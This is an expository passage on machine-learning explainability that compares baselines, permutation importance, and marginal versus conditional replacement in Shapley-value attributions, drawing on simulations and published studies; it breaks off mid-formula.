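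### Do realistic values give more accurate relevances?

Published comparisons have not shown that values from real inputs produce better attributions than zeros or noise. Most comparisons use an ablation test, which ranks an input's features by relevance, removes the highest-ranked ones and measures how much the output or the accuracy falls. A steep fall counts in favour of the baseline that produced the ranking, but the test has a difficulty of its own because it also has to replace the removed features with something.

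Sturmfels and colleagues ran such tests on 1,000 correctly classified photographs with Inception V4, an image classification network, and drew 500 samples for each baseline. They removed the top-ranked pixels by setting them to the mean or by blurring them. Baselines of training images and of uniform noise did better than most others. A blurred baseline did equally well when the test itself blurred the pixels. When they removed a box around the centre of the relevance map, all the baselines performed about equally and only slightly better than a random map. They published curves without a table of scores and did not name a best baseline. Uniform noise does not resemble a real photograph, so its good result suggests that the training images did well for some reason other than realism.

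*On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) is the main early experiment on tabular data. It tested six types of baseline with four attribution methods on five datasets, with 1,993 to 50,000 rows and 11 to 561 features. The researchers replaced the top-ranked features with random noise and measured the fall in the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Averages over training rows, constant values, blurred values and Gaussian noise centred on the input all did well. Uniform noise and values furthest from the input often did little or no better than a random control. On the credit card fraud data, all the baselines performed equally well.

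Haug and colleagues suggested that relevances improve as the baseline gets closer to the distribution of the data. Their good result for constants can still be consistent with this, because they had standardized the continuous features to a mean of zero, so a baseline of zeros was the mean of each of these features and well inside the data. The experiment provides little evidence about zeros that lie outside the range, such as a blood pressure of zero.

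More recent results are also mixed. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) compared attribution methods on 1,000 test inputs from each of three tabular datasets. Two of the methods differ mainly in their baseline. Integrated Gradients started from the mean, and Expected Gradients started from training data. Each cell gives the result for the mean, then for training data.

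| Dataset | Directional insertion (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike sharing | 0.819 / 0.636 | 0.514 / 0.486 | 0.641 / 0.706 | 6.4 / 38.4 |
| California housing | 2.229 / 2.125 | 0.534 / 0.535 | 1.011 / 1.053 | 13.9 / 28.1 |
| Wine quality | 1.371 / 1.116 | 0.704 / 0.726 | 0.894 / 0.852 | 5.5 / 18.8 |

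Directional insertion checks whether features with positive relevances raise the prediction and features with negative relevances lower it. The mean baseline did better on all three datasets, though only narrowly for California housing. Sufficiency is the change in the prediction when only the top fifth of features keep their values, and comprehensiveness is the change when the top fifth lose theirs. Neither baseline was consistently better on both measures. The sufficiency test sets the other features to the mean, which may favour the mean baseline.

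Sensitivity, the largest change in the relevances after a tiny change to the input, was two to six times higher with training data. Sampling may explain part of the difference, because Sturmfels and colleagues found that relevances take more samples to settle when the baselines come from a distribution.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested eight versions of the Shapley value on five datasets and studied 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts. In their ablation test, where lower is better, zeros scored 0.11, marginal replacement 0.16 and the mean 0.19, with standard deviations of about 0.1. But the odds that reviewers called an explanation clear were 0.57 times the average for zeros, compared with 1.18 for marginal replacement and 1.52 for values drawn independently. Independent draws are less realistic than joint draws, so clarity did not simply increase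 with realism. No version reliably improved the accuracy of the reviewers' decisions.

The choice of replacement values can greatly change an attribution. Xu and colleagues estimated how much each square foot adds to the price their model predicts for a house. For pairs of homes, they divided the difference in Shapley values by the difference in floor area. The average was $95 with zeros, $149 with the mean, $170 with uniform noise, $172 with marginal replacement and $234 with conditional replacement. If the features' effects simply added up, the first four methods would agree exactly, because the baseline cancels out of the difference. Their disagreement therefore comes from interactions between features. Uniform noise gave almost the same answer as marginal replacement, which uses real values, and there is no true figure to check either against.

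Similar problems arise outside tabular data. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compared twelve baselines for images and found that their effects varied from network to network. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a study of components inside language models, replaced everything outside a selected group of components. Using zeros left the prediction intact in 33 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent when using values from other inputs. Zeros did better partly because they also removed components that worked against the prediction.

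A better ablation test would not necessarily settle the matter. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods depends heavily on the test's replacement values. Retraining the model on the altered data avoids unfamiliar inputs, but the retrained model can use a correlated feature in place of a removed one. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that this can make a correct attribution look wrong.

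Even when a synthetic model's formula is known, the formula alone does not determine the relevances, as the loan model shows. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark of such models, defines its correct answers relative to a chosen baseline. A method that uses another baseline can lose points there even if it computes the relevances for its own baseline perfectly.

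## When does shuffling produce impossible inputs?

Shuffling a column makes it independent of all the others, so it can produce impossible combinations, such as a 24-year-old with 30 years of service.

Suppose that half the people in a medical dataset are women and 10 percent of the women are pregnant. Shuffling the pregnancy column reassigns its "yes" values without regard to sex, so about half of them go to men.

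| | Before the shuffle | After the shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnant women | 5% | 2.5% |
| Other women | 45% | 47.5% |
| Pregnant men | 0% | 2.5% |
| Other men | 50% | 47.5% |

Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model score pregnant men as often as pregnant women, as Hooker, Mentch and Zhou point out in *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (2021), the published version of *Please Stop Permuting Features*. Shuffling the sex column instead would produce the same combinations, so the importance measured for sex has the same problem.

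A figure of 2.5 percent understates the effect on the relevances. Rows that keep the same pregnancy value contribute nothing, and only about 9.5 percent of rows change (4.75 percent from yes to no and 4.75 percent from no to yes). Pregnant men make up more than a quarter of these. For any one man, they account for the whole result. With the full dataset as the reference set, his relevance for pregnancy is

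0.05 × [ f(man, not pregnant) − f(man, pregnant) ]

and nothing in the training data determines the second output. Conditional replacement would give him a relevance of zero, because every man in the data has a "no".

### How far do the new rows lie from the data?

Shuffling can produce combinations that are only unlikely and others that are physically or logically impossible. *Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2023) gives examples of both. Combining the youngest age among criminal defendants with the largest number of prior arrests would describe a very unlikely person. Impossible combinations include patients whose systolic blood pressure is below their diastolic pressure and people who finished high school before they were born.

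The share of impossible rows depends on how tightly the features are linked. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) describes an extreme case. These telescopes photograph the faint flashes that gamma rays cause in the atmosphere. The features of each flash include its brightness, width and length, as well as the logarithm of brightness divided by width times length. Shuffling only that last feature makes nearly every row violate the formula that defines it.

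With continuous features, the line between unusual and impossible inputs is often unclear. Mase and colleagues point out that no reliable method can determine exactly where a distribution ends. A row far from the training data is a problem even if it is possible in principle, because the model has to extrapolate. Training fits a model to the rows it is given, and its output elsewhere depends largely on the learning method.

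### The simulations of Hooker, Mentch and Zhou

To find out whether extrapolation distorts permutation importance, Hooker and colleagues generated data from a formula they knew:

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0·x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise

Every feature is uniform between 0 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1. All the features are independent except x₁ and x₂, which are linked by a Gaussian copula. To generate these two, we draw two normally distributed numbers with a chosen correlation and convert each to its percentile. Both features are still uniform, but they tend to rise and fall together.

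Hooker and colleagues compared a correlation of 0 between features x₁ and x₂ with one of 0.9. At 0.9, the two features differ by more than 0.5 in fewer than one row in a thousand. Shuffling either feature raises that share to a quarter of the rows.

For each correlation, the researchers generated 2,000 observations and trained a random forest, a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 nodes, and a linear model. They computed permutation importance on the training data and, for the forests, also computed Breiman's out-of-bag version. They then ranked the ten features from least to most important and averaged the ranks over 50 repetitions according to the text, or 10 according to the caption of the results figure.

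Since all ten features have the same spread, their true ranking follows the size of their coefficients. The order is x₆, x₇, x₈, then x₁ through x₅, which are tied, then x₉ and x₁₀.

At a correlation of 0, all three kinds of model reproduced this order, including the tie. At 0.9, the forests and neural networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, even though all five have the same coefficient. They often ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₉ too, although x₉ should score 44 percent higher because importance grows with the square of the coefficient. The linear models kept the correct order, as expected from the least-squares formula given earlier.

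The researchers then lowered the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ to 0.8, which ties them with x₈ and gives them a true average rank of 4. They tried seven correlations from 0 to 0.9 and six sample sizes from 100 to 5,000, with 20 simulations for each combination. In small samples, any correlation made x₁ and x₂ look more important than x₃, x₄ and x₅, especially by the out-of-bag measure. Larger samples removed this error when the correlation was weak, but when it was strong, the average rank of x₁ and x₂ fell as the sample grew and never dropped below 5.

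This bias matters when analysts use permutation importance to choose features. A common procedure repeatedly discards the least important feature and trains a new forest. Here it would keep both x₁ and x₂, although each adds little once the other is in the model, and could discard a feature with a larger coefficient. Hooker and colleagues cite a large 2010 simulation study by Nicodemus and colleagues, which had already found that out-of-bag importance overrates correlated features.

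### Why forests overrate correlated features

A second simulation shows the mechanism with two features. The outcome is x₁ plus a little noise, so x₂ is irrelevant, but the copula still links the features at 0.9. Hooker and colleagues trained random forests on 200 points and repeated this 100 times. On a plot of x₁ against x₂, the original points lie along the diagonal from bottom left to top right, while the shuffled points fill the whole square, including the two corners where there were no original data.

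Each tree in a forest divides the square into rectangles called leaves. It predicts the average outcome of the training points in the leaf where the new input falls. A leaf that covers an empty corner must also include some training points, which can be far from the corner.

Suppose a training point has x₁ = x₂ = 0.1 and an outcome of about 0.1, and shuffling raises its x₂ to 0.9. The true outcome would not change, but the new point is in the top left corner, where there are no data. A tree predicts about 0.1 for it if the leaf it falls in also covers the points at the bottom left, and about 0.9 if that leaf covers the points at the top right instead. If 30 percent of the trees have the second kind of leaf, the forest predicts 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34. The irrelevant x₂ then gets a relevance of 0.1 − 0.34 = −0.24.

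Trees split on x₂ because it is nearly as informative as x₁ within the data. Random forests also usually consider only a random subset of the features at each split, so x₁ is unavailable at some splits. If the features were independent, the training data would include points in the top left corner with outcomes near 0.1, and the forest would learn that x₂ makes little difference there.

In plots of the average forest, the lines of equal prediction were nearly vertical where there were data, as they should be for an outcome that depends only on x₁. Outside the data, they tilted towards the diagonal. The forest therefore approximated the truth well on real inputs, and testing it on them would not have revealed the problem.

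Long leaves only partly explain why x₁ and x₂, which both affect the outcome, gained importance in the ten-feature results. Hooker and colleagues add that the correlation strengthens the pair's joint signal. When x₁ and x₂ rise and fall together, the variance of their sum nearly doubles, so the trees split more often on one or the other.

### Why neural networks do so too

A neural network's output in a corner with no training data can differ from one training run to the next. Hooker and colleagues trained 100 networks, each with 20 hidden nodes, on data from the two-feature formula. The standard deviation between the networks' predictions rose sharply away from the diagonal. The researchers compare this to the large swings of a high-degree polynomial outside the range of its data, but only suspect that the cause is similar.

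Variation between networks raises permutation importance even if the networks are right on average. Suppose two networks both predict the original row exactly, but for the shuffled row one's output is 0.3 too high and the other's is 0.3 too low. The relevances of −0.3 and +0.3 cancel, but the squared error rises by 0.09 for both networks. Averaging over several networks can therefore reduce the problem for relevances but not for importances. In a forest, the errors tend to have the same sign, because the distant training points pull the prediction towards their own outcomes.

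*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) plots two highly correlated features before and after a shuffle and finds many of the new points far outside the training data. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) also blame extrapolation and propose restricted alternatives, which the next section covers.

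### Bike rentals

Hooker and colleagues also compared two measures of importance on a public record of hourly bike rentals. They trained a random forest to predict the logarithm of the number of rentals from 14 features. One measure was the usual out-of-bag permutation importance. For the other, they shuffled a feature, trained a new forest on the shuffled data and measured the loss of accuracy. The new forest does not have to extrapolate, since its training data contain the same mixed rows.

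Many features ranked similarly on both measures, but temperature ranked high on the out-of-bag measure and quite low after retraining. An analyst who screened features by out-of-bag importance might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which the researchers say could harm later analysis.

This is weaker evidence than the simulations, because nobody knows the true importance of temperature for bike rentals. The two measures would also disagree without any extrapolation, because a retrained forest can make up for the lost temperatures with related features such as the season, as in Breiman's diabetes example. For a linear model fitted by least squares, Hooker and colleagues show that retraining on a shuffled feature measures only the part of the feature that the others cannot predict. At a correlation of 0.9, that part is about a fifth of the feature's variance, so retraining would give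 about a fifth of the ordinary permutation importance even though the linear model extrapolates correctly. The comparison therefore shows that the choice of measure can change which features an analyst keeps, but not how much of the disagreement comes from extrapolation.

### The argument for breaking the dependence

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend marginal replacement on causal grounds, in response to Lundberg and Lee's conditional definition of SHAP. They do not discuss extrapolation, but their argument implies that pairing values that never occur together is not a mistake if the analyst wants to know which features the model uses.

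A feature of a real person is distinct from the corresponding input to the program. For example, a man's pregnancy status is a fact about him that nobody can change, but the entry in the pregnancy field is a number that anyone can change while leaving the other fields alone. The program's inputs cause its output, regardless of how sex and pregnancy are causally related in the world.

Changing an input by hand is an intervention, in the terminology of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who writes do(X = x) for setting X to x. An intervention differs from an observation. If we observe that a person is pregnant, we also learn that she is a woman. If we type "pregnant" into the form, the entry for sex stays as it was. When we set the inputs in S to their values in x, the others keep their usual joint distribution, so

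E[ f(X), given do(inputs in S = their values in x) ] = E[ f(values of x in S, values of X in the rest) ]

The right-hand side uses marginal replacement. Conditional replacement would also change the distribution of the other inputs, and their effect would be attributed to the feature under study.

Janzing and colleagues illustrate this with the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores x₂. Both features are 0 or 1, each with probability one half, and they are always equal. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to explain. With conditional replacement, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, and the Shapley values are 0.25 for each feature. With marginal replacement, they are 0.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. If relevance is supposed to show what the model uses, the conditional score of 0.25 for x₂ is wrong.

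They also tested the two kinds of replacement numerically. One experiment used simulated, normally distributed data with 3 or 10 features. The other used four features chosen at random from a dataset of smartphone movement recordings, with a linear model fitted to predict one from the other three. Over 1,000 runs, marginal replacement came closer to the correct relevances and was especially precise for features with a coefficient of zero. However, all the models were linear, and the researchers defined the correct relevances by the same formula that marginal replacement gives for such models. Hooker and colleagues found no distortion for linear models, so the experiments don't test the extrapolation objection.

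The argument has still been influential. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) credits it with the adoption of marginal replacement in much recent work on Shapley values.

### Does it answer the extrapolation objection?

Hooker and colleagues distinguish a "model audit", which summarizes how a given model behaves, from using a model to learn about the process that generated the data. In their two-feature simulation, the forest does respond to x₂ in the empty corners, so an auditor who reports some importance for x₂ describes the forest correctly. A scientist who concludes that x₂ affects the outcome is mistaken. Janzing and colleagues defend the auditor's number, but they explicitly set aside causal relations in the outside world, so their argument doesn't support the scientist's conclusion.

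An audit can run into trouble too. In the example with two equal features, marginal replacement evaluates the model at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. Here are four models that all output 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1), with the Shapley values for the input (1, 1):

| Model | Output at (1, 0) | Output at (0, 1) | Marginal: x₁, x₂ | Conditional: x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
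| x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| x₁ × x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| erratic off the data | 10 | −10 | 5.25, −4.75 | 0.25, 0.25 |

The four models give identical outputs for every input they will ever receive, so no test on real data could tell them apart. The marginal values correctly describe what each program would do if someone set its inputs by hand. For the first two models, they also show which feature the formula uses, and conditional replacement cannot show this. But the last pair of values does little to explain why a model that only ever outputs 0 or 1 gave a 1.

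A developer can use unrealistic inputs to hide a model's bias. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) describes a 2020 attack by Slack and colleagues on models that base their decisions about real people entirely on a sensitive feature such as race. Slack and colleagues changed the models' outputs only for unrealistic inputs, and the Shapley values for race disappeared, even though the decisions about real people were as biased as before. An auditor relying on those values would have wrongly concluded that the models didn't use race in those decisions.

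A model's off-data behaviour matters if the model can receive such inputs. A hospital has good reason to find out how its model handles a pregnant man if clerks sometimes tick the wrong box, but the output has no practical consequence if the software rejects that entry. In the telescope data, the analysis software computes one feature from three others. An analyst can overwrite the computed value alone, but a real change in brightness would change both that value and a feature used to compute it. Sarpong and Commey therefore recommend marginal replacement for debugging and causal questions assuming the features can be changed independently.

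Blöbaum and Minorics, who co-wrote the 2019 defence, have since moved part of the way towards the critics. In later work with Taufiq, they still treat replacement as an intervention, but they argue that a model is characterized mainly by its behaviour on realistic inputs. They therefore average only over composite inputs that lie within the region of the data. They still reject conditional replacement, because it can give similar relevances to two correlated features when the model depends on only one.

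*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious drawbacks in both methods, since marginal replacement takes the model outside its training distribution and conditional replacement needs a further model of how the features are related. Janzing and colleagues give a sound reason to accept the first drawback when the question is which inputs a program responds to. They do not show that the program's responses to impossible inputs are informative about its decisions on real ones.

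## Can replacements be limited to plausible combinations?

Conditional replacement avoids impossible inputs in principle, because it draws a feature's new value from people who match the explained input on the features that stay in place. However, exact matches are rare. A lender with thousands of past applicants may have none with the same age, debt and job history as the person it has just rejected. An analyst therefore has to accept approximate matches or build a second model of how the features depend on one another. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) uses approximate matches, drawing new values from the input's nearest neighbours on the features that stay in place. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes that if a second model is used, any errors in its estimated distribution carry over into the relevances.

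### Shuffling within groups

If we shuffle the pregnancy column separately among women and among men, the "yes" values move only between women. The shuffled data therefore contain no pregnant men, and pregnancy is still related to sex exactly as before.

*Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) extended this idea to features of any type. In its example, hospitals with higher complication rates have higher mortality, but not when compared with hospitals whose patients are equally ill. Ordinary shuffling breaks the link between complication rates and both mortality and severity of illness, so complications can look important when only severity matters. Shuffling among hospitals with similar patients preserves the link to severity.

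A continuous feature such as severity has no ready-made groups, so Strobl and colleagues take them from the forest itself:

1. Choose the features to hold roughly fixed, for example those whose correlation with the feature of interest is at least 0.2.
2. In each tree, collect every threshold at which the tree splits one of these features. Extend each threshold across the whole input space, which divides the space into cells.
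3. Shuffle the feature of interest among the out-of-bag rows in the same cell.
4. Measure the loss of accuracy for that tree, and average over the trees.

They tested this on simulated data with twelve features. Four features had pairwise correlations of 0.9 and coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0. Four uncorrelated features had coefficients of −5, −5, −2 and 0, and the other four had no effect. Over 500 runs, ordinary shuffling gave the correlated features scores that were much too high. With shuffling inside cells, the correlated features with a coefficient of 5 scored about the same as the uncorrelated ones with −5. The correlated features with coefficients of 2 and 0 still scored too high, but by much less than with ordinary shuffling.

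Strobl and colleagues count the equal scores as a success because the coefficients are equally large. But exact conditional replacement would produce unequal scores. Each correlated feature shares about 87 percent of its variance with the other three, so its importance in the true formula would be only about 13 percent of an uncorrelated feature's. The cells were probably too coarse to hold the other features fixed.

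Finer cells have a different problem, because a cell with only one row leaves nothing to shuffle. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, warn that holding every other feature fixed would shrink the cells and limit the effect of the shuffle. Their software lets the user choose how strong the evidence of an association must be before a feature helps define the cells. A stricter threshold brings the result closer to ordinary permutation importance.

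### Shuffling residuals

Fisher and colleagues proposed a method that needs no groups. The analyst predicts the feature from all the others, subtracts each prediction from the actual value, and shuffles only the differences, called residuals. Each row's new value is its own prediction plus a residual from another row.

Suppose a model predicts a person's years in their current job as half the number of years since they turned 20. The prediction is 2 years for a 24-year-old and 19 for a 58-year-old. A 58-year-old with 30 years of service therefore has a residual of +11. Ordinary shuffling could assign all 30 years to the 24-year-old, while residual shuffling would add the residual to the 24-year-old's prediction, giving 2 + 11 = 13 years. This is closer to the data but still impossible, because the person would have started the job at age 11. A 58-year-old who changed jobs a year ago has a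 residual of −18, which would give the 24-year-old −16 years of service. Residual shuffling fails here because residuals vary more among older people.

Borgonovo and colleagues address this by converting the features to a normal distribution before they shuffle the residuals. Their algorithm handles each feature as follows:

1. Convert every column to normal scores. A value's percentile in its column determines its score, so the median becomes 0 and the 97.5th percentile becomes 1.96.
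2. Predict the feature's normal scores from those of the other features, using a flexible regression.
3. Subtract the predictions from the scores and shuffle the residuals among the rows.
4. Add each row's new residual to its own prediction.
5. Convert the result back to the original scale by taking the value at the corresponding percentile.

Suppose the normal scores of two features have a correlation of 0.9, and the second feature is at its 10th percentile in a given row, a score of −1.28. The predicted score for the first feature is 0.9 × −1.28 = −1.15. Adding a residual of, for example, +0.5 gives a new score of −0.65, which converts to the 26th percentile. About 95 percent of replacements generated this way lie between the 2nd and 38th percentiles, whereas ordinary shuffling could supply any value in the column.

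Step 5 keeps every new value within the observed range, so nobody gets −16 years of service, but this doesn't guarantee that the new combinations are realistic. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new rows have the same joint distribution as the original ones if the features are linked by a Gaussian copula, as in the simulations of Hooker and colleagues. The features' normal scores then have a multivariate normal distribution, so the residuals are independent of the other features and any residual could have occurred in any row. A yes/no column doesn't meet the condition exactly, because it has only two distinct scores.

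Borgonovo and colleagues also tried knockoffs, which Barber and Candès introduced in 2015 to select features. A knockoff is an artificial column, generated without using the outcome, that can be swapped with the original column without changing the joint distribution of the features. Hooker and colleagues had already used knockoffs in place of shuffled columns. Borgonovo and colleagues generate them from the normal scores and convert them back, with a guarantee under the same condition. According to *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations*, Watson and Wright used knockoffs in significance tests of whether a set of features improves a model's predictions beyond what other chosen features provide.

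### What happened to the importances

Borgonovo and colleagues applied their methods to the ten-feature simulation by Hooker and colleagues. They first computed the true importances under conditional replacement, using the formula that generated the data instead of a trained model. For the two correlated features, the true importance fell from 0.1667 when their correlation was 0 to 0.0332 when it was 0.9.

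The fall to 0.0332 does not mean the first number was wrong, because 0.0332 measures only what one of the two features adds once the other is known. With marginal replacement, the same formula gives 0.1667 at any correlation, because neither the coefficients nor the spread of the features changes. The value of 0.0332 is lower than the 0.0438 for feature x₇, whose coefficient is half as large, so an analyst who read conditional importance as effect size would rank these features in the wrong order.

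Averaged over 50 repetitions, both restricted methods came close to the true values for linear models and neural networks, but their results varied more for random forests. Ordinary shuffling overestimated the importance of the correlated pair only in the forests. Hooker and colleagues had found the same bias in neural networks, so the bias may depend on how the network is trained.

The effect was larger in the Boston Housing data, which has 506 districts and 13 features. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear model that included the products of all pairs of features. Under ordinary shuffling, the most important feature was ZN, the share of land zoned for large lots. Shuffling it raised the squared error by about 220. House prices have a variance of only 84, so the model then did far worse than guessing the average price for every district. Residual shuffling with normal scores reduced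 the importance of ZN to 0.72, and knockoffs reduced it to 54.

Part of any such fall is expected even without extrapolation, as the simulation shows. But Borgonovo and colleagues also found that ordinary shuffling produced a heavy tail of extreme predictions, which disappeared with restricted shuffling. SHAP values for the same model had a similar problem. One district with a predicted price of 6.0 (in thousands of dollars) had a relevance of 448 for its property tax rate, and the composite inputs used to compute that relevance included one with a predicted price of about −1,000.

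The two restricted methods give 0.72 and 54, which differ by a factor of 75. They would estimate the same quantity if the Gaussian-copula condition held and the model predicted perfectly, so at least one of them is probably still producing rows unlike the data.

The random forest was little affected on the same data. A forest's output is an average of training outcomes, so it cannot be far outside their range, while a product of two features can become very large when both are high. The benefit of restricted shuffling therefore depends on the type of model.

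### Cohort Shapley

Mase and colleagues avoid generating new rows altogether. Their method, cohort Shapley, averages the model's outputs over groups of real inputs:

1. For each feature, decide which values count as similar to the explained input's. For a yes/no feature this usually means the same answer, and for income it could mean the same band.
2. For each set S of features, collect all the real inputs that are similar on every feature in S. This is the cohort, and it always includes the explained input.
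3. Let v(S) be the average output over the cohort, and compute Shapley values from these averages.

An important feature is one that changes the average a lot when the cohort narrows to inputs that are similar on it.

In an example by Mase and colleagues, three features are each 0 or 1, and the model is f = x₁ − 2x₂. When all eight combinations are equally common, the features of the input (0, 0, 0) have relevances of −0.5, 1 and 0. If the combination (1, 1, 0) is impossible and the other seven are equally common, the relevances become −0.55, 0.95 and 0.03. The third feature now has nonzero relevance, even though the model doesn't use it, because its value gives some information about the other two.

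Cohort Shapley needs only a model's outputs, so an analyst can use it without access to the model. Mase and colleagues applied it to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending and does not take race as an input. They explained the gap between actual and predicted reoffending in data on 5,278 Black and white defendants in Florida. Race had an average relevance of −0.036 for Black defendants and +0.054 for white defendants, so the predictions were too high for Black defendants and too low for white defendants. Mase and colleagues caution that the data are probably inadequate for judging the tool's merits.

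The method depends on how the analyst defines similarity, and cohorts shrink quickly as more features have to match. Ten features with five bands each allow almost ten million combinations, so a cohort that matches on all ten may contain only the explained input. The exact calculation's running time also grows exponentially with the number of features. Hama, Mase and Owen (2023), in *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, developed an approximation whose running time grows only with the number of inputs times the number of features, and used it on a chemistry problem with 1,024 features.

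### Enforcing known rules

Some impossible combinations break an exact rule that a database may already record. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, August 2026) uses such rules to restrict Shapley calculations. In its loan example, a table has columns for age and life stage (young, middle or older), and each age belongs to exactly one life stage. Kernel SHAP, a common way to approximate SHAP values for any model, can produce the impossible combination of age 35 and "older".

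RelShap collects rules from the database design, the query that produced the table and the table itself, and the user can review them. One rule, for example, derives life stage from age, so whenever a calculation keeps the age of 35, it also sets life stage to "middle". Features that no rule determines still get their values by marginal replacement, unless the analyst chooses another method. For one rejected 35-year-old, Kernel SHAP gave life stage the highest relevance, 0.23, while RelShap gave it exactly zero and ranked age first.

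To test RelShap, Lee and colleagues built a model that outputs 1 for ages above 50 and 0 otherwise, and adds an extra amount only when age and life stage contradict each other. Kernel SHAP broke the rule in 31.8 percent of the feature sets it evaluated. Conditional SHAP, which estimates the conditional distribution, broke it in 4.8 percent, and the method of Taufiq and colleagues, which restricts inputs to the region of the data, broke it in 5.1 percent. RelShap never broke the rule and always gave age more relevance than life stage. As the extra amount grew, Kernel SHAP increasingly favoured life stage.

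The test model behaves abnormally only when an input breaks the rule, so a method that enforces the rule was certain to perform best. The results for the other two restricted methods are more informative because they show that an estimated distribution can still allow some combinations that an exact rule excludes.

RelShap cannot exclude a combination that no rule forbids, such as a 24-year-old with 30 years of service in a database without a limit on years in the job. It can also learn false rules from small tables. If every applicant has a different income, income appears to determine every other column. By default, the search considers only rules in which one or two columns determine another, so it would miss the rule for the telescope feature computed from three others unless the user raised the limit.

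### Two identical features

Even exact conditional replacement changes what the relevances mean. In the example by Janzing and colleagues, where the model is f = x₁ and the two features are always equal, conditional replacement of one feature at a time gives a third result for the input (1, 1):

| Method | Relevance of x₁ | Relevance of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal replacement, one feature at a time | 0.5 | 0 |
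| Conditional replacement, one feature at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When x₂ stays at 1, the new value of x₁ is always 1, so the output doesn't change. Both relevances are therefore zero, even though x₁ alone determines the output. The zeros correctly show that each feature is redundant once the other is known, but an analyst who dropped both features would lose all the information.

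Conditional Shapley values differ because the calculation starts with neither feature known. The feature that comes first in an order reveals the other and gets the full 0.5, so each feature averages 0.25 across the two orders.

Methods called "conditional" can therefore treat information shared by two features in opposite ways. One-at-a-time methods, such as those of Strobl and colleagues and Borgonovo and colleagues, give neither feature credit for it, while conditional Shapley values and cohort Shapley divide the credit between them.

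*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option, but it requires knowing how the features cause one another, which few datasets record. If x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ to 1 also changes x₁, and each feature gets 0.25. If a hidden common cause makes them equal, setting x₂ does not change x₁, so x₁ gets 0.5 and x₂ gets 0, as with marginal replacement.

### True to the model or true to the data?

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither kind of replacement is always right. Marginal replacement is "true to the model" because it gives credit only to features the model uses. Conditional replacement is "true to the data" because it accounts for how features occur together. The paper illustrates each with an experiment on linear models.

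In the first, a rejected loan applicant wants to know what to change. Chen and colleagues trained a model on Lending Club data, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and changed up to ten of them to their average values, in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. This follows almost directly from the setup, since a marginal Shapley value in a linear model equals the change in output when the feature moves to its average. But it shows a practical problem with crediting an unused feature, because an applicant who changes that feature gains nothing.

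In the second experiment, on scientific discovery, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a Lasso, a linear model that sets many coefficients to zero and tends to select only some genes from a correlated group. Conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal ones did. If the Lasso selects a gene that merely correlates with a causal one, conditional replacement can still give the causal gene credit.

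However, a different model, an Elastic Net, did about as well with marginal Shapley values. It spreads its coefficients over correlated genes and took seconds to fit, whereas the conditional calculation took six hours. Learning about the world therefore doesn't always require conditional replacement.

Debeer and Strobl also use genetics as an example, but want correlated genes to be treated in the opposite way. When the goal is to find the biological cause of a disease, they prefer a measure that gives less credit to genes that are only neighbours of the causal ones. Shapley values that share credit would work against this. They also give the example of a company choosing between two new screening tests. If the company can use only one test, it should pick the one with the strongest relation to the disease. If it already uses an established test, it needs to know what each new test would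 add. A measure that discounts shared information suits only the second case.

Giving credit to unused features can also help detect indirect discrimination, where a model that never receives race relies on features that reveal it. Chen and colleagues examine a model that predicts mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they included body mass index in the analysis, which the model did not use, conditional replacement gave it credit and the other features' relevances shrank. The relevances thus depend on which unused features the analyst includes. Mase and colleagues warn that sharing credit between race and a closely related feature can also make race look less important than it is.

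Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, identify a further trade-off. They prove that conditional replacement gives the same relevances to any two models that agree on all realistic inputs, which rules out the attack by Slack and colleagues. But the relevances may be less stable when the input changes slightly. If a model's output changes by at most L per unit of change in the input, the same limit applies to v(S) under marginal replacement. Under conditional replacement, the limit they derive is

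L + 2BM

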